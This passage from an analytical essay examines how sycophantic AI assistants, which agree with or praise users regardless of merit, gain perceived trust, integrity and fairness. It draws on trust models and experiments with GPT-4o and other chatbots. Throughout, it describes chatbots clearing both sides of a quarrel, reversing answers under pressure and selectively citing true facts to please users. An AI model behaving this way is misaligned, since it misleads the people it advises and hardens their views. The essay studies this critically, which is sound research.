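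The mentor from the 1995 paper can help to distinguish what someone wants from what is good for them. Suppose, in a scene the paper does not include, that the mentor learns the promotion committee considers the protégé's reports careless. The protégé asks how things look, hoping to hear that the promotion is safe. A mentor who says it is safe gives the protégé what they want to hear. One who passes on the criticism while there is still time to improve the reports disappoints the protégé but makes the promotion more likely. Only the second mentor fits the paper's definition of benevolence.

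Someone who equates a person's good with what they want could reply that the protégé also wants the promotion, so the bad news serves a desire too. That is true, and it makes the case against flattery less paternalistic, because the case doesn't need a theory of what is good for people regardless of what they want. It only needs to distinguish wanting to hear that something is true from wanting it to be true. The bakery owner wants both reassurance tonight and a solvent bakery next year, and an assistant that approves the forecast reassures the owner but puts the bakery at risk.

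The objection has more force when the person can no longer act on the truth. A man whose wife has died asks whether he should have called the doctor a day earlier. The honest answer may be that nobody knows, and an adviser who dwells on the small chance that it would have helped does him no good. Reassurance can also help someone perform. A job applicant who asks about their CV an hour before the interview can't fill a gap in it, but reassurance can help them go in calmer.

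Praise can also be useful in other ways. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, distinguish flattery, which aims at personal gain, from compliments, which can be purely kind. Accurate praise may encourage an able student who is close to giving up. Plutarch observes that people take criticism more patiently from a friend who is equally ready to praise them, so praise can make later criticism easier to use. An agreement-seeking assistant will encourage the user in most of these cases, and this may well do good.

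The same assistant would also reassure the applicant three weeks before the interview, when they still had time to fix the CV. This suggests a companion to the counterfactual test for agreement-seeking, in which a tester varies what would help the user but not what they hope to hear. For example, the tester could ask about the same CV three weeks before an interview and again an hour before. An adviser who cared about the applicant's good would point out the gap three weeks before and offer encouragement an hour before. An assistant that gave the same reassurance both times would be responding only to the applicant's hopes.

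Plutarch used a similar test to tell a flatterer from a friend, asking whether a service aims to please or to help. The test is good but hard to apply from inside a conversation. The applicant who gets reassurance an hour before the interview can't tell whether the same assistant would have warned them earlier.

### When people see through flattery

Research on human flattery suggests when its targets accept it as goodwill. Much of this research goes back to a 1964 book on ingratiation by the psychologist Edward Jones, who observed that people usually ingratiate themselves to get something, such as a date, a loan or a raise. People typically flatter someone of higher status. Vonk explains that observers recognise this easily because the flatterer's dependence on the other person alerts them to a possible ulterior motive.

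Gordon (1996) combined experiments in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of a person's performance and a significantly stronger effect on how much others liked the person. This pattern suits the benevolence account better than the ability account, because liking someone is closer to believing they mean well than to believing they are good at their job. But one can like a charming person without expecting any help from them.

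*Political Skills which Increase Income*, a forum article, summarises the figures from Gordon's 69 studies. Each figure is a standardised difference, *d*, which is the gap in average ratings between people who used a tactic and people who didn't, divided by the usual spread in ratings. The last column gives the chance, calculated from *d*, that a randomly chosen person who used the tactic would be rated higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve.

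| Tactic | *d* | Chance of the better rating |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.31 | 59% |
| Conforming to the target's opinions | 0.23 | 56% |
| Doing favours | 0.05 | 51% |

Flattery and opinion conformity, the human counterparts of an assistant's praise and stance adaptation, worked better than favours. This is odd if people were looking for evidence of benevolence, since a favour demands more of the giver than a compliment does. Perhaps a favour from a near-stranger more obviously calls for one in return.

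All these effects are modest, and they were smaller, though still present, when the target recognised the ingratiation. The average effect of ingratiation outside the laboratory was negative. According to the discussion below the article, the setting no longer made a significant difference once Gordon's analysis accounted for how transparent the tactic was. People in real workplaces may be better at noticing when colleagues are trying to ingratiate themselves.

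The same act can look generous or calculating. *Impressions of impression management* gives the example of John, who volunteers to help paint his boss's house. Readers might infer that John is helpful or that he is ingratiating himself, and the paper argues that they can suspect the ulterior motive as spontaneously as they infer any other trait. Hartman found that students working in teams liked a teammate more when they thought that person's motives were more sincere. The data were correlational, so students may also have assumed better motives in teammates they already liked.

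How a person treats somebody else often confirms a suspicion about them. *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998) reports experiments in which participants suspected an ulterior motive when a person was pleasant to superiors. Unpleasant behaviour towards subordinates confirmed the suspicion, and participants judged a person who did both to be extremely dislikeable and "slimy".

Users have little opportunity to make this comparison with an assistant. It has no subordinates to mistreat, and it may be equally charming to everybody. Users would have evidence of flattery if they saw it praise a rival bakery's hopeless plan just as warmly, or tell somebody with the opposite opinion that they were right, but they seldom see other people's conversations. The assistant also does not visibly depend on the user, so one of the main cues that make people suspicious of human flatterers is missing.

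### Targets and bystanders

Researchers have long compared how flattery affects its target with how it affects bystanders, as the title of a paper by Jones, Stires and colleagues (1968), *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders*, indicates. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) combined 18 articles on how job candidates and employees try to make a good impression. Some studies used ratings from the interviewer, who was the target of these efforts, while others used ratings from an observer.

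Tactics directed at the other person, including flattery, opinion conformity and favours, had a correlation with interview ratings of 0.21 when the interviewer did the rating and 0.09 when an observer did. For all tactics together, including self-promotion, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.11, and the second was not statistically significant. All four correlations are corrected for measurement error. The first comparison rests on only eight samples of interviewers and four of observers, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the size of the gap is doubtful. The raters also judged interview performance, not the candidate's goodwill toward the interviewer.

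Peck and Levashina attribute the gap to mental load. An interviewer has to ask questions and keep the conversation going while judging the answers, which makes it hard to separate a candidate's charm from their qualifications, whereas an observer only has to judge. Peck and Levashina suggest that employers who want more accurate ratings could have one person ask the questions and another rate the candidate.

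Rogers and colleagues draw on research that instead emphasises how flattery benefits its target. Praise is pleasant and raises self-esteem. It also matches most people's good opinion of themselves, so it doesn't seem to them to need explaining. People find it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of them, and they may feel they owe something in return for a compliment. Observers get none of these benefits and are freer to ask what the flatterer wants. Plutarch opens his essay with a similar idea, that self-love makes people poor judges of themselves.

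Mental load should matter less for a chatbot's user, who can stop and reread a reply, than for someone in a live interview. Rereading would do less to correct a wish to believe the compliment, because the bakery owner who returns to the conversation the next morning still has the same plan and the same reasons for wanting it to be good.

Jones thought that the flatterer and the target may both avoid looking closely at their exchange, because each is getting what they want. A conversation with an assistant is similar, except that only the user can be avoiding anything. There is usually no bystander to interrupt it. A business partner who read the same conversation would be better placed to notice that the assistant had ignored the figure in the appendix.

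The partner might also think less of the owner for believing it. Across seven studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in all, Rogers and colleagues found that observers often saw leaders who granted favours to flatterers as naive. As a result, they thought the leaders less competent and the organisation less fair. Leaders the observers didn't know could seem slightly warmer, because granting a favour looks generous.

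Flattery can still affect people who recognise it. *Does insincere flattery work?*, a blog post, quotes the abstract of a marketing study by Chan and Sengupta that distinguishes people's considered judgment of a flatterer from their more automatic attitude. People may correct their judgment for the flattery, but the automatic attitude can remain favourable, and the study found that this attitude had more influence on what followed. A user who knows that an assistant praises everyone might therefore discount the praise when asked about it but still feel that the assistant is on their side.

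## Whether agreement-seeking erodes or raises perceived integrity

A bakery owner can feel that an assistant is on their side without knowing whether it would take anyone's side. Mayer and colleagues treat that question as a matter of integrity, which requires both that the trustee keep to principles and that the trustor find those principles acceptable. An agreement-seeking assistant fails the first requirement but meets the second. Its assessment of a forecast changes with the user, so it isn't keeping to any principle of honest assessment, but the principles it voices are the user's own, which the user naturally finds acceptable.

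Suppose the owner believes that a small shop should pay its staff well even if this delays the first profit. The assistant agrees and gives good reasons, so the owner concludes that the assistant has decent values. A rival owner who thinks wages should follow the market asks the same assistant, which agrees with him too, and he draws the same conclusion. Each owner has evidence that the assistant's principles are acceptable but hasn't seen whether it keeps to them.

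Mayer and colleagues take the two parts from the philosopher Lynne McFall. On their reading, a person who follows some set of principles has what McFall calls personal integrity, while moral integrity also requires that the principles be acceptable. They add that only the overall level of perceived integrity matters for trust, whatever the reasons behind it. An assistant's integrity rating could therefore stay the same because agreement raised one part and lowered the other.

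### Whether "always agree" is a principle

An assistant that always agrees is, in one sense, consistent. It follows the same rule when it approves a forecast for an optimist and condemns it for a pessimist. Mayer and colleagues argue that consistency is insufficient for integrity, but this only partly settles the matter because their example is a self-serving trustee. An assistant with nothing to gain isn't obviously self-serving, so the case against its integrity depends on whether users would accept its rule. An owner deciding whether to take out a loan would presumably reject "agree with whoever is asking", since the assistant would agree whether or not the loan was a good idea.

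In the 1987 article *Integrity*, McFall considers a very similar case, in which someone praises a man called Harold for the great integrity of his single-minded pursuit of approval. McFall doubts that anyone could say this with a straight face. One reason may be that a principle has to rule something out. People can see that a shopkeeper is honest when the shopkeeper loses a sale by telling the truth, but a person whose aim is approval never gives it up for the sake of something else.

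Predictability doesn't help either. If an employee always agrees with the boss, the boss can predict the employee's opinion and has no reason to ask for it.

However, users will probably think the assistant changes its mind when given good reasons, which is an admirable principle, rather than that it always agrees. In an experiment by Sun and Wang, one participant noticed that a chatbot was agreeing with him and thought this was because he was making good points. Another thought an AI could properly adjust its view if the user's arguments were valid. Sun and Wang had instructed both chatbots to take the participant's side. A user would have to give an assistant a bad argument to find out whether it agrees regardless of the reasons, and few people think their own arguments are bad.

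### Where value congruence belongs

Shared values are evidence of different things in the two trust models. The term value congruence comes from a 1993 paper by Sitkin and Roth, who defined it as the compatibility of an employee's beliefs and values with those of the organisation's culture. Mayer and colleagues judged this to be similar to integrity, although it compares the employee with an organisation rather than with the trustor. Lee and See grouped value congruence with loyalty and benevolence under purpose.

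Values can reasonably be classed under integrity, because they are principles that people act on, or under purpose, because they indicate what somebody is trying to achieve. These choices conflict when the models are combined, because Lee and See match integrity with process and benevolence with purpose. Openness causes the same problem in reverse, because Mayer and colleagues count the openness in Butler's list of trust conditions as part of benevolence, while Lee and See count it under process.

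| What the user notices | Mayer and colleagues | Expected counterpart | Where Lee and See put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant shares my values | Integrity | Process | Purpose |
| The assistant is open with me | Benevolence | Purpose | Process |

If an experiment found that people trust an assistant more when it shares their view of fair wages, a researcher using the 1995 model would attribute the increase to integrity, while one using the 2004 model would attribute it to purpose, the counterpart of benevolence. They could easily think they disagreed, even though they would be describing the same result.

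Both placements also assume that the trustee's values are its own. Shared values matter because they help predict what the trustee will do when the trustor isn't there. A manager who shares the owner's view of wages, for example, will probably treat the staff fairly while the owner is on holiday. But if an assistant has picked up its values from the owner, those values predict only what it will tell the owner.

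### What one conversation reveals about process

In Lee and See's terms, the rule that connects a user's opinion to the assistant's answer is process information. A user sees only the answer that the rule produces for their own opinion.

Naveed and Fain measured how often each of their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini cleared both sides of blame in the same conflict, which users normally miss. They used 1,591 conflicts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, each told once by the original poster and once from the opposing side.

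| Version of the chatbot | Cleared both sides |
|---|---|
| Instructed to be objective | 19.4% |
| No instructions | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 62.7% |

Some of these double verdicts may be defensible, since two people can quarrel without either behaving badly. But all four versions judged the same conflicts, so that can't explain why the rate more than tripled. If two flatmates separately asked the ordinary version about a quarrel of this kind, it would clear both of them about one time in four. Each would see only their own verdict and the reasons for it, so it would look like a judgment.

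An agreeing assistant can also seem open, in the sense of receptive, because it asks for the user's ideas and takes them up. But an adviser can be receptive and still hide how they reach their conclusions, and an assistant that welcomes every idea gives no sign that it would have welcomed the opposite one. Users who mistake receptiveness for transparency will think they know more about the assistant's process than they do. Evidence that agreement makes a chatbot seem to have an open personality is also slight. In two of Rehani and colleagues' studies, uncritical agreement correlated at 0.05 and 0.19 with a short personality measure of openness, a trait that has more to do with imagination than with candour.

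A user who checks an assistant's integrity by looking for lies or contradictions might find none, even after seeing both flatmates' conversations. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination, in which a model introduces falsehoods. It models a sycophantic assistant as one that picks examples that would be likely if the user's hypothesis were right, instead of examples that the real process produces. Every example can be true. An assistant could tell the optimistic baker about the nearby railway station and the pessimistic one about the neighbouring bakery's 150 customers without telling either anything false.

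### Agreement with and without praise

The four assistants in the bakery example correspond roughly to four versions of GPT-4o that Sun and Wang compared. Each of 224 Americans talked with one assigned version about self-driving cars, for about six minutes on average. Sun and Wang chose the topic because opinion on it was fairly evenly divided in a pretest, with 45% of people positive and 40% negative.

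All four versions had the same background material, and each began with the benefits and drawbacks of self-driving cars before asking for the participant's opinion. The two adaptive versions then argued only for the participant's side, while the two consistent versions continued to present both. One version of each kind praised the participant with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other kept a neutral, professional tone.

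Afterwards, participants rated how artificial and insincere the replies seemed, and how much the chatbot seemed to be pretending to please its users. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to score perceived authenticity from 1 to 7. Authenticity is close to the first part of integrity, keeping to principles, but the score doesn't measure whether the chatbot's values are acceptable.

| Bakery assistant | Version in the experiment | Perceived authenticity |
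|---|---|---|
| Plain agreer | Adaptive, neutral tone | 4.09 |
| Praising critic | Consistent, with praise | 4.03 |
| Plain critic | Consistent, neutral tone | 3.71 |
| Praising agreer | Adaptive, with praise | 3.55 |

Adapting to the participant's opinion raised the chatbot's authenticity rating by 0.38 points when the tone was neutral and lowered it by 0.48 points when the chatbot also gave praise. These effects nearly cancel when averaged across tones. The evidence that the effect of agreement depends on tone is modest. The interaction is statistically significant (*p* = 0.033) but explains only about 2% of the variation. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so neither the rise nor the fall is well supported by itself.

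Sun and Wang also estimated that adaptation, by changing how authentic the chatbot seemed, raised trust when its tone was neutral and lowered trust when it gave praise. The pattern held for cognitive trust (whether the chatbot seemed reliable and expert), affective trust (whether it seemed caring) and willingness to keep using it. The analysis assumes that authenticity produces trust, but participants rated both in the same questionnaire, and some may have called the chatbot insincere because they already distrusted it.

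Authenticity was only one of the routes to trust in the experiment. Participants felt less reactance, or irritation at feeling pushed, with the adaptive versions than with the consistent ones (2.09 versus 2.75), and this reduction raised cognitive trust by an estimated 0.25. Praise raised it by another 0.16 by making the chatbot seem more like a human presence. The adaptive version that gave praise benefited from both effects, so although it seemed the least authentic of the four, it wasn't necessarily the least trusted.

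Praise may have drawn attention to the agreement. Twenty-six participants who used the praising, adaptive version were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". Yet when asked directly, participants rated the praising versions only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81), perhaps because agreement itself sounds like a compliment.

The bakery owner can't use authenticity to choose between these assistants, because the two that scored highest are the praising critic, which warns about the forecast, and the plain agreer, which doesn't. In an exploratory analysis, the plain agreer was also the most likely to leave participants' opinions intact or stronger, doing so for 72.9% of those who started with an opinion, compared with 57.1% for the plain critic. The comparison with the bakery is loose, because Sun and Wang's consistent versions gave both sides of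 an open question, whereas the bakery's plain critic points out a mistake. Somebody who wants a straight answer may find a list of pros and cons evasive, so a critic that pointed out a mistake might have scored higher.

Other research also suggests that excess, more than agreement itself, makes people doubt an assistant's honesty. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), about 1,000 people read accounts of conflicts at work or in private life, each with a chatbot's reply. The replies were critical, neutral, mildly supportive, strongly approving or effusive. Readers' trust, an average of ratings for trustworthiness, honesty and reliability, rose from the critical replies to the neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell for the more approving ones. The fall was clearest in conflicts at work. Approval and praise increased together, so it is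 unclear which of them readers objected to.

One of Yu and Rau's questions asked whether the assistant would have agreed even if the user had clearly been in the wrong. This is the counterfactual test again, but readers had to guess the result. Scores on the full set of six questions rose most sharply between the mildly supportive replies and the strongly approving ones, which were the first to include praise. People can't see how an assistant would have treated somebody else, but they seem to infer it from exaggeration. Rehani and colleagues' findings are consistent with this. The more obsequious onlookers found a chatbot, the less conscientious they thought it was (correlations of −0.22 and −0.25), while uncritical agreement had no such relation.

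### Why an agreeing chatbot can seem unbiased

Mayer and colleagues also count fairness towards integrity, and here agreement seems to help an assistant even when it comes with validation.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, some with one told to affirm their view, and some with one told to question it. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third added Claude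 and Gemini and separated facts from validation by having some chatbots supply facts for or against the participant's view and others only validate or disagree with it.

Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Rathje and colleagues attributed these changes to the one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment to the validation.

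Participants reasonably judged the disagreeable chatbots biased, since those chatbots were instructed to push against them, but they mistook chatbots that pushed the other way for neutral ones. People would make this mistake if they measured bias from their own position. For example, on a scale of opinions on gun control from −5 to +5, an even-handed account would be at 0. A supporter at +3 would see that account as three points biased and a chatbot at +3 as neutral. An opponent at −3 would also see a chatbot as neutral if it had moved to −3. Both would call the chatbot fair, although it gave them answers six points apart.

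This result seems to conflict with Sun and Wang's, in which the chatbot that praised and agreed seemed the least authentic. However, participants in the two experiments answered different questions, and a person can notice that a chatbot is flattering them and still think its position is correct. Political views may also matter more to people than views on self-driving cars, and a chatbot can affirm somebody's view of abortion without praising every remark. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that people placed more moral trust, the belief that a model has integrity, in a more sycophantic assistant.

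### What happens when users find out

If users perceive integrity only because they don't know the rule behind the answers, telling them the rule should lower that perception. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In the study, 2,610 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o over eight turns. Some saw no label, and some saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI. Others saw a warning that it might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong, and one version added that such behaviour harms relationships and well-being.

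The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The sycophancy warning lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and perceived objectivity by 0.11, both small effects. It did not reliably change how right people thought they were or whether they intended to repair the relationship, and they felt just as understood. A general warning that a chatbot may agree too readily is weak evidence about any particular reply, so each user could still think they deserved the agreement they got.

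People who find out for themselves react more strongly, at least those who write about it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum on ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. They found four main ways in which users noticed sycophancy:

- Some recognised stock praise, such as an opening line that called an ordinary question beautiful or perfect.
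- Some tested the chatbot on things they already knew. One startup founder proposed bad business ideas on purpose and found that it supported them all. Others pretended to be a different person.
- Some compared its answers with books, search results, other chatbots or earlier versions of ChatGPT.
- Some caught it contradicting itself, often after they had put a question differently.

Users who pretend to be somebody else are doing something close to the counterfactual test by hand. Contradictory answers damaged perceived integrity most clearly. One user saw ChatGPT reverse its answers on subjects from dental care to cars, and concluded that it was built to agree and was no longer reliable. Stock praise also led to distrust, but many users found it merely irritating.

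Noshin and colleagues searched a forum for 73 words related to sycophancy, so they mostly found people who had already noticed it and can't tell how many never do. Most of the students who debugged programs with Bo's chatbots didn't notice the sycophancy. Some people on the forum also wanted affirmation, particularly those dealing with trauma or isolation, and for them an assistant that agrees may be keeping to a principle they accept.

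### The order in which the evidence arrives

Mayer and colleagues expect people to see evidence of integrity early in a relationship and evidence of benevolence later. An agreement-seeking assistant nearly reverses this order, because it can seem benevolent from the first reply, but a user can notice inconsistency only after getting at least two answers to compare.

A new user can still ask other people about the assistant, but their reports are less useful than reports about a manager. If two employees with opposing interests both call a manager fair, that is good evidence, because the manager can't have ruled in favour of both. But an agreement-seeking assistant can agree with both a supporter and an opponent of gun control, so each might find it unbiased and recommend it to the other.

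Some invented figures show how slowly the user's own evidence can build up. Suppose that in 5% of conversations the owner returns to an old subject from the opposite angle, that the assistant reverses itself in 60% of those, and that the owner notices half of the reversals. The chance of catching a contradiction in any one conversation is then 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 1.5%, and the chance of having caught at least one after *n* conversations is

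1 − 0.985^*n*

This comes to 14% after ten conversations and reaches 50% only after 46. An owner who never changes their mind would rarely return to a subject from the opposite side and might never catch one. Agreement can make owners less likely to change their minds, since Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots left people more certain of their views.

An assistant can reverse its answer much sooner when the user argues with it. When a simulated user pressed for a different answer, Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic chatbot changed its answer within the first two turns on 86% of questions, compared with 29% for the objective one. But a real user who presses for a wrong answer usually believes it, and will take the reversal as a sign that the assistant responds to good arguments.

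The experiments so far mostly cover the beginning of this process. Sun and Wang's participants had about six minutes with a chatbot, and Rathje and colleagues' conversations were also brief, so people saw plenty of apparent goodwill and at most one change of position. The forum posts come from people who had used ChatGPT long enough to notice its inconsistencies. Somebody who finds a contradiction in the first week may decide that the assistant has no principles, while somebody who has found it supportive for a year may dismiss the same contradiction as a glitch. Researchers could test this by showing the same reversal to some users in their first session and to others in their twentieth.

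## Whether experiments can tell the trust factors apart

A bakery owner might trust an agreeable assistant because it seems able, caring or principled. Argument alone can't settle how much each of these plausible reasons contributes, but an experiment could help if it measured more than one kind of trust after the same conversation. Cheng and colleagues did this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, published in *Science* in March 2026.

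### Approval against disapproval

In the two experiments with imagined dilemmas, participants imagined themselves in one of four personal conflicts adapted from online forum posts. Forum users had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the posters. In one conflict, a man announces his wife's pregnancy to relatives at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Some participants read a sycophantic reply, in which the assistant told the man he had done nothing wrong and had been thoughtful. Others read a reply in which it called his decision insensitive and poorly thought out. One experiment also varied the style of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

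In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They told both versions to be polite, respectful and empathetic.

Participants then rated the adviser from 0 to 7 on ten descriptions. Four formed a score for performance trust, roughly the belief that the adviser is capable and reliable, and six formed a score for moral trust. The table shows how many points higher the scores were with the sycophantic replies, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

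| Experiment | Participants | Performance trust | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, style varied | 804 | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) |
| Imagined dilemma, source varied | 801 | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | 0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

The top row shows figures for replies in a machine-like style. Across both styles, the rises were 0.27 and 0.29 points, or about 6% each. In the live chat, the rises were 8% for performance trust and 9% for moral trust. The *Science* article and the October 2025 preprint give the same percentages.

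There was no neutral condition, so all these figures compare approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. The results would look the same if approval had left trust unchanged and disapproval had lowered it. Naveed and Fain's results suggest this explanation, because people trusted their blunt chatbot less than an ordinary one but trusted their sycophantic chatbots no more than the ordinary one.

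In the live chat, performance trust and moral trust rose by nearly the same number of points, but moral ratings varied more across people. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, performance trust rose by about 0.31 standard deviations and moral trust by about 0.27. The 0.02-point gap between the rises also does not establish that the two effects are equal. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.6 across participants, the true gap could be as large as 0.2 points in either direction, almost half the size of either effect.

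### Warm and machine-like replies

For the experiment on style, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend. The Cheng and colleagues preprint gives separate estimates for approval, warmth and their interaction. Adding these together gives the following differences from the machine-like critical reply.

| Reply | Performance trust | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like, critical | 0 | 0 |
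| Machine-like, approving | +0.47 | +0.61 |
| Warm, critical | +0.16 | +0.41 |
| Warm, approving | +0.25 | +0.39 |

Approval raised moral trust by 0.61 points when the reply was machine-like and had almost no effect (−0.02) when the reply was warm. The *Science* article gives the interaction for moral trust as −0.57, while the preprint gives −0.63 and lists −0.57 for a different outcome, willingness to use the assistant again. The preprint's figure fits the overall rise of 0.29 better, but with either figure, approval has almost no effect on moral trust when the reply is warm. The interaction for performance trust was −0.38 and not statistically significant.

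This resembles Sun and Wang's finding that agreement made a chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral but less authentic when it also gave praise. Both results are imprecise. The preprint's interval for the moral-trust interaction runs from −1.16 to −0.10, so approval may still have helped the warm assistant somewhat.

The warm replies also differed in more than warmth. In the warm, critical reply about the pregnancy, the assistant stressed the importance of being honest, as a friend would be, and ended by promising support. Participants rated how truthful and genuine the assistant was. Some of its gain in moral trust may therefore have come from its claim to be honest.

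### Three explanations for similar rises

Agreement could raise both scores because it gives people evidence about each factor. When an assistant agrees with a user who believes they behaved well, the user has some reason to think that it judges conflicts competently, cares about the user and has decent principles. If so, several perceptions really do change, and the changes happen to be similar in size.

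The similarity could instead come from a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the ratings of every specific quality. A user who enjoyed the conversation might then call the assistant meticulous without having seen it check anything. A third possibility is that people may distinguish between the factors in ways the questionnaires don't measure.

These accounts predict different results in experiments that researchers could run.

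| Experiment | Evidence account | Halo account | Measurement account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant agrees only about arithmetic, or only about values | Arithmetic mainly raises ability, values mainly raise integrity | All ratings rise in both cases | All ratings rise in both cases |
| An unexpected bonus puts users in a good mood before they rate the assistant | No change | All ratings rise | No particular prediction |
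| Users also rate something unrelated, such as the assistant's speed | Speed rating stays the same | Speed rating rises too | Speed rating stays the same |
| Users learn something that bears on one factor only | That factor's rating changes most | That rating changes, and the others follow | All ratings change together |

Cheng and colleagues' experiment on the source of advice comes closest to the last row. Participants who believed a person had written the reply rated it 1.09 points higher on moral trust and 0.56 points higher on performance trust than those who believed an AI had. This counts against a strong version of the measurement account, because the difference in moral trust was almost twice the difference in performance trust on the same questionnaire. Warmth also seemed to affect moral trust more than performance trust, at least in critical replies.

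Ratings of the reply's overall quality give the halo account some support. They rose by 0.46 points in the live chat, about as much as trust did, but a sincere belief that the advice was good would have the same effect. A halo explains the results for style less well. If approval and warmth each improve the general impression, a reply with both should do best, but the warm approving reply gained no more moral trust than the warm critical one. The machine-like critical reply was rated about 4.4 out of 7, so ratings had room to rise.

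### What the moral trust score combines

The ratings came from the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire that psychologists developed for rating robots. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the full second version, which has 20 items, four for each of five qualities: reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent. Reliable and competent make up performance trust, and the other three make up moral trust. Cheng and colleagues used ten items, which fall into five pairs.

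| Items | Score | Quality in the questionnaire | Nearest factor in Mayer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, meticulous | Performance | Competent | Ability |
| Dependable, consistent | Performance | Reliable | Integrity |
| Moral, has integrity | Moral | Ethical | Integrity |
| Truthful, genuine | Moral | Transparent | Integrity |
| Considerate, has goodwill | Moral | Benevolent | Benevolence |

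The *Science* article describes moral trust as "belief in integrity", but two of the six items in the score, *considerate* and *has goodwill*, concern benevolence. Readers therefore can't tell from the published averages whether approval made the assistant seem principled or kind. The moral score could rise by 0.45 points because all six items rose by 0.45, or because the two benevolence items rose by 1.35 while the other four stayed the same.

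Performance trust is also a mixture by the standards of the 1995 model, which counts consistency and reliability towards integrity. Suppose that approval raised only perceived integrity, by *x* points on each of the six integrity items in the table. The two scores would then rise by

moral trust: 4*x*/6

performance trust: 2*x*/4

The live chat's rise of 0.45 in moral trust gives *x* = 0.675, which implies a rise of 0.34 in performance trust. The observed rise was 0.43, and its interval easily includes 0.34. For the machine-like replies in the style experiment, the same calculation predicts a rise of 0.46, and the observed rise was 0.47. Similar rises on the two scores are therefore compatible with a change in a single factor of the 1995 model. Other combinations fit as well, so these results don't establish that the factor is integrity.

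Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe how they arrived at the five qualities. In the study behind the measure's second version, 92 people sorted 41 trust-related words into two to six groups of their own choosing. Although fewer groups would have been less work, 74% of people made four or more, and their most common labels for the groups matched the five qualities.

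People distinguish the factors less clearly when they rate one agent, such as a robot, than when they sort words. The five subscales often correlate above 0.5 with each other, and statistical analysis usually yields only two groups of items. Malle and Ullman suggest that people's concepts may distinguish more kinds of trust than their judgments do. But they also report a study from Ullman's dissertation in which information about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence ratings more than the others. Benevolence ratings can therefore diverge from other ratings of moral trust when people have evidence specifically about benevolence.

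An earlier experiment, Ullman and Malle's *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), found less separation. People read about a robot, rated it, and rated it again after its behaviour had changed. For example, an airport security robot might go from completing its task seven times out of ten to four times out of ten. Among the 759 people analysed, evidence about one quality also changed ratings of others. Ratings of "reliable" and "capable" moved together, as did ratings of "ethical" and "sincere", and the two pairs also moved in rather similar ways. The questionnaire didn't yet include benevolence, and the changes meant to show capability or sincerity had little effect on any rating.

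*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports a laboratory session in which a robot deliberately violated people's trust. Moral trust fell significantly (*p* = 0.003), but the change in performance trust was not significant (*p* = 0.07). The analysis included only 14 people, so this is weak evidence that the two scores responded differently.

Outside reviewers have also found gaps in the documentation. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) entry lists Malle and Ullman's paper as meeting 3 of 13 guidelines for reporting how a questionnaire was developed. This score rates the reporting, not accuracy, and according to the entry, much of the missing information is in the dissertation.

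### Items that agreement raises by itself

Researchers could try to tell the trust factors apart with a questionnaire that scores ability, benevolence and integrity separately. *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) provides one, with six statements about ability, five about benevolence and six about integrity. Employees rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The statements concern top management, but researchers could easily substitute an AI assistant.

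Agreement would affect these statements very differently, even within one factor. The table uses the example of an assistant that sides with the user in a quarrel.

| Statement about the assistant, paraphrased | Factor | Likely effect of agreement by itself |
|---|---|---|
| I like its values | Integrity | Rises, because the assistant has just voiced the user's own values |
| It has a strong sense of justice | Integrity | Rises if the user thinks justice is on their side |
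| It tries hard to be fair to others | Integrity | Could fall if the user notices that the other person's side is missing |
| Its behaviour isn't very consistent (reverse-scored) | Integrity | No change until the user has answers to compare |
| My needs and desires matter to it | Benevolence | Rises, at least for desires |
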